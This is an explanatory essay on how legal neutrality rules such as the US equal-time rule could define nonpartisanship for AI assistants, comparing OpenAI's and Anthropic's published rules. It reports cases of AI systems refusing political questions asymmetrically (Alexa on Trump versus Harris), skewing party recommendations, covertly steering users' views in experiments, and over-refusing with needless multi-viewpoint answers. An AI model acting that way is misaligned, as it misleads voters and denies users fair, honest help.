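# Using Legal Neutrality Rules to Define Nonpartisanship for AI Assistants

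## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be nonpartisan, and why look to law?

Roughly, an AI assistant is nonpartisan if its answers do not favour one political side over another. "AI assistant" here means a general-purpose conversational system that takes requests from the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Lawmakers have for decades demanded political neutrality from other speakers, such as broadcasters, charities, civil servants and teachers. Nobody has yet settled what neutrality requires of AI assistants, which answer voters one at a time.

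An AI assistant asked "Who should I vote for in the Senate race?" can decline, set out each candidate's platform, or ask what the voter cares about and name a candidate. People do ask chatbots such questions in earnest. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of US adults reported using chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a voter who got all three kinds of answer from Claude. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed a ballot and asked Claude how to fill it in. Claude declined. Taylor then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, and Claude gave her voter guides, a description of each race and, for mayor, advice to back the incumbent, Karen Bass.

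Refusing a political question can make an assistant look partisan. In September 2024, reporters asked Amazon's Alexa why someone should vote for Donald Trump, and it answered that it could not promote a party or a candidate. When they asked the same about Kamala Harris, it gave reasons, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers*. Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon that the contrast suggested interference in the election, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham* reports. OpenAI wrote in an earlier edition of its rules for its models that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda," as quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. The Dutch data protection authority, however, treats refusal as the safe choice, since an assistant that names no candidate or party promotes none. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens'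 *AP warns* (2025), it called on chatbot providers to prevent the use of their systems for voting advice.

Listing the platforms avoids that problem, but somebody still has to decide which candidates to include, in what order and in whose words. California voters faced 61 candidates for governor in 2026. The source material is also uneven. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said in a Philadelphia Inquirer story that current tools probably help candidates who are louder in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have already begun publishing in formats that chatbots use more readily, such as bullet points. Listing platforms also risks false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

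A voter who states some values and asks which candidate matches them is asking for help sorting candidates by those values, even if a recommendation sounds partisan. But assistants have done this badly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that show voters which parties stand closest to their views. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked either PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the figure passed 80%. Some parties almost never came first, even when the user's input matched their positions exactly.

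Developers first settle which answer an assistant should give through a model specification, a published description of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its own version a "formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. The constitution distinguishes users from operators, the businesses and developers that build products on a model and can adjust its default behaviour. This distinction is important in politics because a campaign can be an operator.

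### Three senses of "partisan"

People who accuse an assistant of partisanship may mean quite different things.

- Candidate or party partisanship: the assistant favours or opposes a candidate or a party. Alexa's answers about Trump and Harris are an example.
- Issue partisanship: the assistant takes one side of a political dispute, such as gun control, without necessarily mentioning a party.
- Ideological partisanship: the assistant's positions across many questions form a pattern that places it somewhere on a political spectrum.

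A chatbot's favouritism between parties does not necessarily match its ideological leaning. The two parties that dominated the Dutch recommendations were PVV, on the far right, and GroenLinks-PvdA, on the left, so the chatbots' heavy favouritism had no single ideological direction. Danish researchers found a similar mismatch, which the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) summarises. When the models answered a candidate questionnaire themselves, their answers placed them at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats. But when asked to recommend parties to fictitious voters based on real candidates' answers, chatbots disproportionately recommended three other parties: the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives or Venstre first.

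A model's overall ideology can also differ from its positions on particular issues. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 language models about bills, court cases and survey questions, and placed their answers on the same scale as those of US legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strong positions in opposite directions cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another. A developer who reported only the average would call that model neutral, though a user who asked about either issue would disagree. The researchers avoid the term "political bias" because, they argue, bias means deviation from neutrality and nobody has defined neutrality well.

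### The case that complete neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it.

According to the philosophical part of the argument, a commitment to neutrality already affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility, and so ranks some viewpoints above others. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are political positions themselves. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because it helps whichever side is already stronger. And no one can fully verify that a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the decision-maker's intent can't be observed.

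Developers train models on text that people wrote and on ratings that people gave, and both carry political slant, usually by accident but sometimes by design. Models also generate text probabilistically, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The argument about the missing centre mainly weakens the case for ideological neutrality, which requires someone to say where the middle is. It is less of a problem for neutrality between candidates, because an assistant can offer the same kind of help with both Senate candidates, and an outsider can check that it did, without anyone locating the centre of American politics. The argument about inaction still applies to candidates, since an assistant that refuses to discuss a little-known challenger leaves the incumbent's advantage in place. Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower neutrality,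 concerning how people justify political principles, may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on values like tolerance.

They propose eight techniques that developers can still use to approximate neutrality, borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour across many answers, and one to the whole population of AI systems. In their notation, M is the system, x is the request and M(x) is the output. The table applies each technique to the Senate question.

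| Level | Technique | Formal definition | What the voter gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | No answer | No help; slanted if it hits one side only |
| Answer | Avoidance | distance from the direct answer y* > k | Facts about how Senate elections work | Frustrating, and the choice of facts can hint at a view |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The case for every reasonable choice | Someone must define "reasonable"; weak claims gain standing |
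| Answer | Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | A recommendation, with a description b(i) of its slant | The slant can still persuade |
| System | Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | The same answer whatever the user's politics | No fit to the voter's own values |
| System | Reflective neutrality | user Uⱼ gets model Mⱼ | An answer that mirrors the user's leaning | Reinforces existing views |
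| System | System transparency | Mᵢ comes with B(i) | A published account of the system's slant | The slant stays |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | variance of M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x) > k | Different advice from different assistants | Contradiction and overload |

K and L stand for two sets of background facts about the user or the topic, and k is a threshold that someone has to choose. Some of the techniques are incompatible, since an assistant cannot both give everyone the same answer and mirror each user. The authors name candidate recommendations as a case where uniform answers may fall short. Taylor's conversation with Claude started with refusal and ended close to reflective neutrality.

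The word "reasonable" in the table is hard to define. Fisher and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought needed no balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 69% of them with several viewpoints. Whether that was excessive caution or proper neutrality depends on which questions one considers open to legitimate dispute, and the definition M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} assumes this has already been decided.

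### How far assistants move opinions

These distinctions matter because experiments show that talking with AI can change people's political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models, which was told to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group, and models told to pack in facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

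Effects on candidate choice are smaller. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) review an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election in which chatbots arguing for Harris or Trump raised support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They compare this with a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice, which is less than one percentage point. The figures may not apply to a real election, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) and real campaigns include many competing messages. Models have since improved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

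All of those models were instructed to persuade, but a model with a hidden slant can also influence people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed a city budget with a model that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats assigned the conservative model shifted an average of 5.7% away from education and 5.5% towards veterans' services. Participants who recognised the slant were no less affected by it.

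There is much weaker evidence that an ordinary assistant with no such instructions shifts people's views. Aldahoul and colleagues found an average shift of 3.5 points towards a model's measured position, but this came from conversations in which they had steered the model to argue one side. When models conversed naturally, the researchers detected no persuasive effect and could rule out an effect as large as the smallest they had registered as meaningful. This suggests that the main concern is whoever writes the instructions, whether developer or operator. An unsteered assistant may still influence votes, however, because the experiment measured attitudes after a policy discussion, whereas some of the voters in The Philadelphia Inquirer asked for names and filled in their ballots from the answers.

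### What law has to offer

Even if neutrality comes in degrees, an official handling a complaint has to decide whether a particular speaker broke the rule on a particular occasion. The need to make such decisions has produced several neutrality regimes, which are bodies of law that require a class of speakers to be politically neutral and set a test and a remedy. They include the US equal-time rule for broadcasters, the former fairness doctrine, the UK standard of due impartiality, the ban on campaign intervention by US charities, and the rules for civil servants and teachers. Together they provide definitions that people have applied for decades, rulings on borderline cases, and a record of where the definitions failed. The failures may be the most useful part, because a developer who writes "be balanced" into a specification is likely to face many of the same disputes.

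Laws don't always define neutrality clearly, however, and a legal rule is worth borrowing only if it contains an actual test. In Verfassungsblog's *When Judges Fall Silent* (2026), the German judge Carolin Dörr complains that the law expects judges to be neutral, yet neither the country's Basic Law nor its Courts Constitution Act defines neutrality. Dörr argues that this vagueness lets people accuse marginal causes of not being neutral while treating the status quo as neutral. Dörr also insists that silence is political, a view similar to one in OpenAI's earlier rules.

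Rules written for broadcasters also don't fit assistants well, because a broadcaster chooses its programmes and sends the same ones to everybody, while an assistant mostly speaks when asked and may answer each person differently. Five questions help clarify what each legal regime would mean for an assistant.

1. Whom does the rule bind? For an assistant the candidates are the developer, the operator and perhaps the user. If a campaign builds a chatbot on a neutral model, someone has to say whether the duty of neutrality follows the model into the product.

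2. What speech does it cover? A rule about candidates leaves issues and ideology alone. It may or may not reach requested advocacy, which is one-sided political content that a user explicitly asks the assistant to write.

3. What is the test? It might turn on equal treatment, on balance, on intent or on likely effect, and the choice can decide the case. Alexa plainly failed a test of equal treatment. On intent Amazon had a defence, since a source told Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* that nobody had scripted the answer about Harris.

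4. Over what unit do we judge compliance? Alexa's refusal to promote a candidate was unobjectionable on its own, and the slant appeared only beside the answer about Harris. One user may never see the other half of such a pair. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports on researchers at MIT who are studying how chatbots answer questions about political races. They consider it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

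5. What is the remedy? A developer can change the model, but the people who have already had their answer may never hear of the correction. Over 43 days, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times, and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times.

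## What do AI developers' own rules say about politics?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to be even-handed about politics by default, but let operators change that default. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about abortion should therefore get a balanced answer, while someone who asks a partisan magazine's chatbot may hear one side, even if that chatbot runs on the same model. OpenAI's rules are more detailed and include examples of good and bad answers, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment.

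OpenAI has been careful about how much neutrality it promises. In January 2025 it deleted a line about AI models being "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). A spokesperson said the company was streamlining the document, and pointed to other OpenAI publications, including the Model Spec.

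### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

The Model Spec of October 27 (OpenAI, 2025) assigns its rules levels of authority, which determine who can override them. Most of the political rules are defaults that an operator or a user can switch off.

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| No help with targeted manipulation of political views | Root | No operator or user |
| Objective point of view | User | An operator or user, by explicit instruction |
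| Perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum | User | An operator or user, by explicit instruction |
| No topic is off limits | Guideline | An operator or user, explicitly or through context |

OpenAI's standard of objectivity depends on the kind of question. On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, so if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should clearly answer that slavery is wrong.

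On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI says its model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This guards against false balance, but acceptance and evidence can conflict, and OpenAI does not say which takes priority. For example, half the electorate may believe a claim that almost no researcher accepts.

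The examples show that OpenAI also cares about tone. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves of a warm yes. It rejects an answer that calls for critical reflection on the nation's history and suggests supporting causes for marginalised groups. The user wanted reassurance, so the criticism was uninvited. But the approved answer describes the holiday as a way to honour history and appreciate the country's freedoms, which some people would consider political too.

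OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering includes manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. Alexa's refusal to give reasons to vote for Trump could count as steering under this rule. However, OpenAI ranks the specific rule against avoiding topics as only a guideline, so context alone can override it. For example, a recipe app can keep its assistant to cooking without explicitly banning politics.

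### Requested advocacy and the ban on targeting

Users can usually get a one-sided argument if they ask for one. OpenAI's approved answers include an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, a critique of OpenAI for not open-sourcing its models, and a persuasive speech for "Candidate X".

OpenAI's rules limit what the model may write in support of violent extremism, but its examples don't make clear where the limit is. The model must refuse to write a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS. It may argue that Stalin was a good leader, provided it mentions the millions of deaths, even though OpenAI labels this request as arguing for a violent extremist. The difference may be that the pamphlet would recruit people to a movement that still exists, but OpenAI doesn't explain this.

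The root-level ban covers content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The model may write a speech for a general audience, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic anxiety to stir up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25. The ban restricts the method of persuasion, whichever side the content favours, so an assistant could obey it fully and still be partisan.

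The line between general arguments and tailored persuasion can be awkward to draw. In one OpenAI example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is leaning towards Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to offer relevant information and general arguments for the rival without tailoring them to him. It reasons that anyone could otherwise get around the ban by posing as the person they hoped to manipulate. Yet the approved answer suggests topics that might interest him "as a parent with young daughters", which is a kind of tailoring.

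The ban also permits a good deal of persuasion. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, models changed opinions most when researchers told them to fill their arguments with facts and evidence, and a user can ask ChatGPT to write that kind of speech for a general audience. OpenAI's usage policies, which bind customers, separately prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. A voter can request one speech for a candidate, but a campaign that generated thousands of messages would break the policies even if the model could not identify who was asking.

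### What an operator can change

In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator turns neutrality off by instructing the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the approved answer begins with "No" and argues against it. An answer that offered varying perspectives would break OpenAI's rules because it would disobey the operator.

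OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, but still gives operators broad latitude. It warns that some intentional deception violates its usage policies and could lead to action against the operator's account.

This fits badly with a rule elsewhere in the same document. When an operator's instructions materially change an answer, the model must not apply them quietly in a way that misleads the user, unless the operator has marked them confidential. In OpenAI's example, an assistant that may only use metric units is asked for the distance to the sun in miles, and it should mention that it can't answer in miles. The assistant in the affirmative action example gives no such notice, though a hidden political instruction seems more likely to mislead someone than a hidden rule about units.

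OpenAI is stricter when local law requires its model to omit information. The model must then tell the user, in every affected answer, what type of information it removed and why. A similar notice for political instructions would let a partisan magazine keep its chatbot while telling readers that the chatbot follows such instructions.

Users of ChatGPT itself get more protection. In its own consumer products, OpenAI commits not to let personalisation override any rule above guideline level, including the rule on keeping an objective point of view. Where users expect objectivity, the model must also keep third-party customisation from introducing biases or omissions that could undermine their ability to form informed opinions.

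### What changed in 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec at least twice more in the following year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 18 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which many political questions contain.

The larger revision came on October 29, when OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

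Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept stronger defaults, including the objective default. Users and operators can still explicitly request a perspective. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also reports that the model can take a side when asked. OpenAI therefore kept the permission for requested advocacy too, at least in substance.

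The new wording makes it clearer that the model should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. This already followed from the 2025 rules, which required an explicit instruction, but it matters more now that OpenAI has added guidance on personalisation using past conversations and memories. If ChatGPT remembers that a user volunteers for the Democrats, it may use that fact to understand a question about canvassing, but it should not start answering tax questions from a Democratic perspective.

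It is less clear whether the ban on targeted manipulation survived, since neither Newsroom America nor Constantin mentions it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command essentially the same and the "red line" principles unchanged. In the 2025 edition, those principles include a promise not to allow OpenAI's models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation, or for eroding participation in civic processes. But this general promise is weaker than the detailed ban because it does not settle whether a model should fulfil a request like the letter to the neighbour. The detailed ban was also the only rule in the table above that operators and users could not switch off.

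Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. This would be a serious weakness for politics, because the examples give words like "objective" and "significant" most of their meaning.

### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic published in January 2026, covers politics much more briefly. Anthropic wants Claude to be fair and trustworthy to people across the political spectrum. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. It should also avoid volunteering political opinions "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do". Operators can change these defaults.

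The comparison with professionals explains why Claude might decline to name a favourite candidate, since a pharmacist would probably decline too. It is less helpful when the user's question is itself political, because most professionals can change the subject but an assistant is supposed to answer.

Published copies of the constitution differ in wording, and some compare Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. These are closer models because all three jobs involve political or personal conflict, but they are neutral in different ways. A judge hears both sides and then rules for one, a mediator doesn't rule at all, and a civil servant carries out the policy of whoever won the election. If a voter asks which candidate fits their values, Claude could recommend one if it followed the judge's role, but not if it followed the mediator's.

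Anthropic expects Claude to work such cases out. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules fail to cover every situation and can produce poor results when a model follows them rigidly. They admit that relying on judgment gives up some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Facts-and-circumstances tests in law involve the same trade-off. Under such a test, a decision-maker weighs all the details of a case instead of applying a fixed rule. This can produce a sensible result in an unusual case, but it gives an outsider little to point to when complaining that an answer was slanted.

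The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models. The company has others for specialised uses that don't fully fit the constitution, so the political defaults may not apply to all of its models.

### Other developers

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish rules of this kind, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Constantin mentions that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

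Meta and xAI have published some of their political instructions in another form, the system prompt, text that a model receives before the conversation starts. Meta's suggested system prompt for Llama 4, released in April 2025, included an instruction not to refuse political prompts from users. In May 2025 xAI began publishing the system prompts for its assistant, Grok. By July they included instructions to look for sources representing all parties, to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the last instruction that month, after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Google dealt with the 2024 elections mainly by restricting which election questions its assistant, Gemini, would answer.

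Unlike a specification, a published prompt shows an instruction the model actually received. But an instruction of a sentence or two cannot explain what to do when the parties disagree about the facts, and the company can replace it overnight.

### The five questions applied

The five questions about legal regimes also apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. The OpenAI column is based on the 2025 edition because its examples allow specific answers.

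| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the rules bind? | The model; usage policies bind operators and users | The model; operators can change the political defaults |
| What speech do they cover? | Any contested topic, with a special rule for political manipulation | Political topics |
| What is the test? | Attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence; no steering | Fairness to people across the spectrum, applied with judgment |
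| Over what unit? | Mostly the single answer | Not specified |
| What is the remedy? | Evaluation and further training; action against accounts | Further training; disclosure of known gaps |

A particular weakness of OpenAI's rules is that their examples mostly assess one answer at a time. Alexa's slant was visible only when someone compared two answers. OpenAI does have a root-level fairness rule that requires "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". In its example, a model must give a geometry proof the same score whether the name on it is Mike or Maria. This test could naturally be extended to swapping Trump for Harris. But the rule mainly concerns demographic details and protected traits. OpenAI can hardly mean it to cover all political slant, because operators cannot override a root-level rule and OpenAI allows them to choose a political side.

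Anthropic's test depends on what people on different sides would accept as fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) makes a similar idea measurable. Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that as many people as possible on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Stray considers objectivity too incoherent a concept to be useful here, and accuracy insufficient because a speaker can deceive people using only true facts.

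In a dispute between two sides, the developer looks for the answer that the largest possible share of each side considers fair, provided the share is the same on both sides. An answer that 70% of each side considers fair would meet the equality condition, but one that 90% of one side and 60% of the other consider fair would not, even though its average is higher.

Outsiders can check whether an answer meets this standard, but not whether it is "objective". The standard works best where a dispute has two recognisable sides, and would be hard to apply to California's 61 candidates for governor. It may also penalise accuracy. If one side rejects a well-established fact, a developer could equalise approval by leaving the fact out, or by wording the answer to annoy the other side equally.

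### What the rules leave undefined

OpenAI can avoid defining "political" for most purposes because its objectivity rule applies to any contested topic. One of its examples is whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. But its ban on political manipulation needs a definition and doesn't have one. OpenAI forbids a letter written to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support banning abortion. Whether the model could write the same men a letter about vaccination depends on whether vaccination is political, and people who disagree about vaccines often disagree about that too.

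The documents are equally vague about which viewpoints an assistant should present. OpenAI asks for "significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources", while Anthropic promises the best case for "most" viewpoints. Neither gives a threshold. A minor party's proposal may have few supporters and little press coverage because it is new, and an assistant that selects views by how widely they are accepted and whether reliable sources support them will tend to leave it out. The same criteria would disadvantage a little-known candidate.

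It is also unclear who decides that a question is settled. OpenAI tells the model to answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective, but its example, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, is too easy to need a rule. The exception for human rights violations is easy to apply to slavery but harder to apply to abortion, because both sides describe their position as a defence of fundamental rights. In practice, the people who write the detailed policies and training examples decide, and the model itself decides when these don't cover a question.

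The documents say little about what happens after a breach. Both companies use their documents in training but admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. Anthropic promises to report such gaps in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. At OpenAI, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests in March that measure how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI also invites public feedback on the rules.

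All of this helps the next version of the model. Neither document gives a hearing to a candidate whom an assistant treated unfairly, or requires anyone to contact the voters who read the answer. A large customer such as the US government can write its own terms into a contract, but an ordinary user can only send feedback or switch to another assistant. OpenAI may cut off an operator who deceives users, but it would first have to find out, and the users best placed to complain may not know that the operator gave the assistant any political instructions.

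## Can an assistant treat candidates as the equal-time rule requires?

An assistant can follow part of the equal-time rule by treating rival candidates alike, but the rule mostly concerns giving candidates airtime, which assistants rarely do. A US broadcaster that gives one candidate airtime must offer that candidate's rivals a comparable opportunity. The rule does not require the broadcaster's own staff to speak neutrally about candidates, but most voters want an assistant to do so.

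### How Section 315 works

Congress put the equal-time rule in Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Candidates for public office*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, enforces it. A claim under the rule goes through five steps.

1. A legally qualified candidate appears on a station. The candidate must have publicly announced a run and be eligible to hold the office. FCC rules also require a place on the ballot or, for a write-in candidate, evidence of a real campaign.

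2. The appearance counts as a "use" of the station. Almost any appearance by voice or picture counts, even if the candidate never mentions politics. But a host who spends an hour praising an absent candidate creates no use.

3. A rival for the same office asks for time. The station must record free airtime in a public political file as soon as possible, but it doesn't have to invite anyone. The rival generally has seven days after the use to make the request.

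4. The station offers equal opportunities, which means comparable time and placement. If the first candidate paid nothing, the rival pays nothing. After Kamala Harris appeared on NBC's *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election, NBC gave Donald Trump free time during its sports coverage the next day.

5. The candidate speaks without censorship. The station may not cut a candidate's words, even if they are false. The Supreme Court therefore held in 1959 that a station is not liable when a candidate defames someone on air.

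Section 315 doesn't oblige a station to give any candidate airtime, so a station can often comply by keeping all the candidates off the air. A separate provision, however, gives candidates for federal office reasonable access.

Four kinds of programme are exempt, so a candidate's appearance on them creates no use:

- a bona fide newscast
- a bona fide news interview
- a bona fide news documentary, if the candidate's appearance is incidental to its subject
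- on-the-spot coverage of a bona fide news event, such as a party convention

Congress added these exemptions in September 1959 because of a dispute in Chicago. Lar Daly, a perennial candidate, ran for mayor that year against the incumbent, Richard J. Daley. Local stations showed Daley in their news programmes, partly because a mayor does newsworthy things such as greeting foreign leaders. Lar Daly demanded equal time, and the FCC agreed. If that decision had stood, a station could hardly have reported on an incumbent during a campaign without giving time to every opponent.

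### Where the definitions failed

The definition of a use depends on who appears, so it covers broadcasts with no political content. According to Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*, many stations refused to show Ronald Reagan's old films from the late 1960s through the 1980s because his opponents could have demanded free time. Stations faced the same problem with Arnold Schwarzenegger's films in 2003, when he ran for governor of California against more than 130 other candidates. A talk-show host could campaign for either man every night without triggering Section 315, as long as the candidate did not appear on the show.

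Debates caused a different problem. Congress suspended the rule for the 1960 presidential race, so the networks could show John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon debating without the minor candidates. In 1962 the FCC decided that debates were not exempt, and presidential nominees did not debate on television again until 1976. The FCC reversed itself in 1975, ruling that a debate could be exempt as a news event if someone other than the broadcaster organised it. It dropped that condition in 1983, though viewers would have seen much the same debate under each interpretation.

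The news interview exemption expanded the most. The FCC asks whether the programme is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether the producers choose guests and content for newsworthiness rather than to help or harm a candidacy. Many programmes that viewers would call entertainment meet these criteria. Freedom Forum's *What Is the Equal Opportunities Rule?* mentions exemptions for Phil Donahue's talk show in 1984 and Howard Stern's in 2003. The FCC even exempted radio programmes hosted by a sitting governor and a sitting senator in Nebraska, as ABC's *Reply Comments in Support of Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026) points out.

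In 2006 Schwarzenegger, by then governor and seeking re-election, appeared on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show*. The campaign of his Democratic opponent, Phil Angelides, filed a complaint against 11 California stations. The FCC's Media Bureau rejected it, ruling that the show's interview portion was bona fide news. This was the first such ruling for a late-night talk show, and it contradicted a 1960 decision about Jack Paar's version of the same programme. The Bureau had a decent reason to be generous, because officials who decide which news is genuine have to judge the content of programmes, which is suspect under the First Amendment.

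### The disputes of 2026

In January 2026 the FCC (2026) told television stations that the 2006 ruling applied only to Leno's show. It said it had received no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the exemption, and that a programme "motivated by partisan purposes" would not. Stations that wanted certainty could petition for a ruling. The guidance followed a count by the conservative Media Research Center, which found that late-night shows had hosted 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials in six months, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*.

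The think tank TechFreedom (2026) objected that the FCC had decided in 2003 that stations did not need a formal declaration before interviewing candidates. Stations relied instead on their own good-faith news judgment. The guidance, which appears to remain in force, makes relying on that judgment much riskier.

The first prominent interview affected was one that Stephen Colbert recorded in February for CBS's *The Late Show*. His guest, James Talarico, was running in the Democratic primary for a US Senate seat in Texas. Colbert told viewers that CBS lawyers had kept the interview off the air. CBS replied that it had only warned the show that two rivals, including Jasmine Crockett, might be entitled to equal time, and had suggested ways to provide it. The show released the interview on YouTube, where Section 315 doesn't apply. The FCC therefore never had to decide whether the show was exempt,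 and the show ended in May.

Talarico had also appeared on *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show. The FCC asked ABC's Houston station whether it had recorded the appearance in its political file and whether the show was bona fide news. In March it directed the station to petition for a ruling, according to *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABCs The View Qualifies*. Some Texas stations that carry ABC's programmes but aren't owned by its parent company, Disney, had already filed equal-time notices, according to *Texas-based ABC affiliates file equal time notices as FCC cracks down* (Flood, 2026).

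ABC mainly argues that the FCC settled the question in 2002, when it ruled that *The View* qualified as a bona fide news interview programme. In its May request for public comment, the FCC (2026) described ABC as relying on a letter from a staff member. Some commenters want the FCC to consider the hosts' opinions, their journalistic credentials, the share of the show devoted to news and the politics of its guests. Republican campaign committees counted 27 guests in the first months of 2026 who defended liberal views and one who offered a conservative perspective. ABC answers that the count includes guests who aren't candidates, whom the law doesn't concern, and omits people who declined an invitation.

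Both answers are reasonable, but such a lopsided count still seems relevant to whether the producers choose guests for newsworthiness. The third part of the FCC's test depends on the producers' motives, and outsiders have little other evidence of them. In July, *FCC Poised to Rule ABC’s “The View” Is Not a News Program* reported that the FCC was preparing to rule against the show. The FCC appears not to have done so by early December, so the 2002 ruling still seems to stand.

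ABC also accuses the FCC of selective enforcement, arguing that the agency has pursued television shows that criticise Trump while ignoring talk radio, where candidates routinely appear without their opponents. Terry and Ugland (2026) examine the same disparity in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*. The January guidance was addressed to television, but its reasoning appears to cover radio equally, according to *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026).

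The FCC says it is applying an old statute that lets stations interview anyone and only stops them from "putting their thumbs on the scale" while they use public airwaves. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, has said that television producers were misreading the Leno ruling and that he saw no similar misreading in radio. *Carr’s FCC ABCs* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that he promised to follow the facts and the law in the case of *The View*. Carr has a point about the Leno ruling, which was a staff decision about one programme. The defence is weaker for *The View*, because the 2002 ruling was about that programme.

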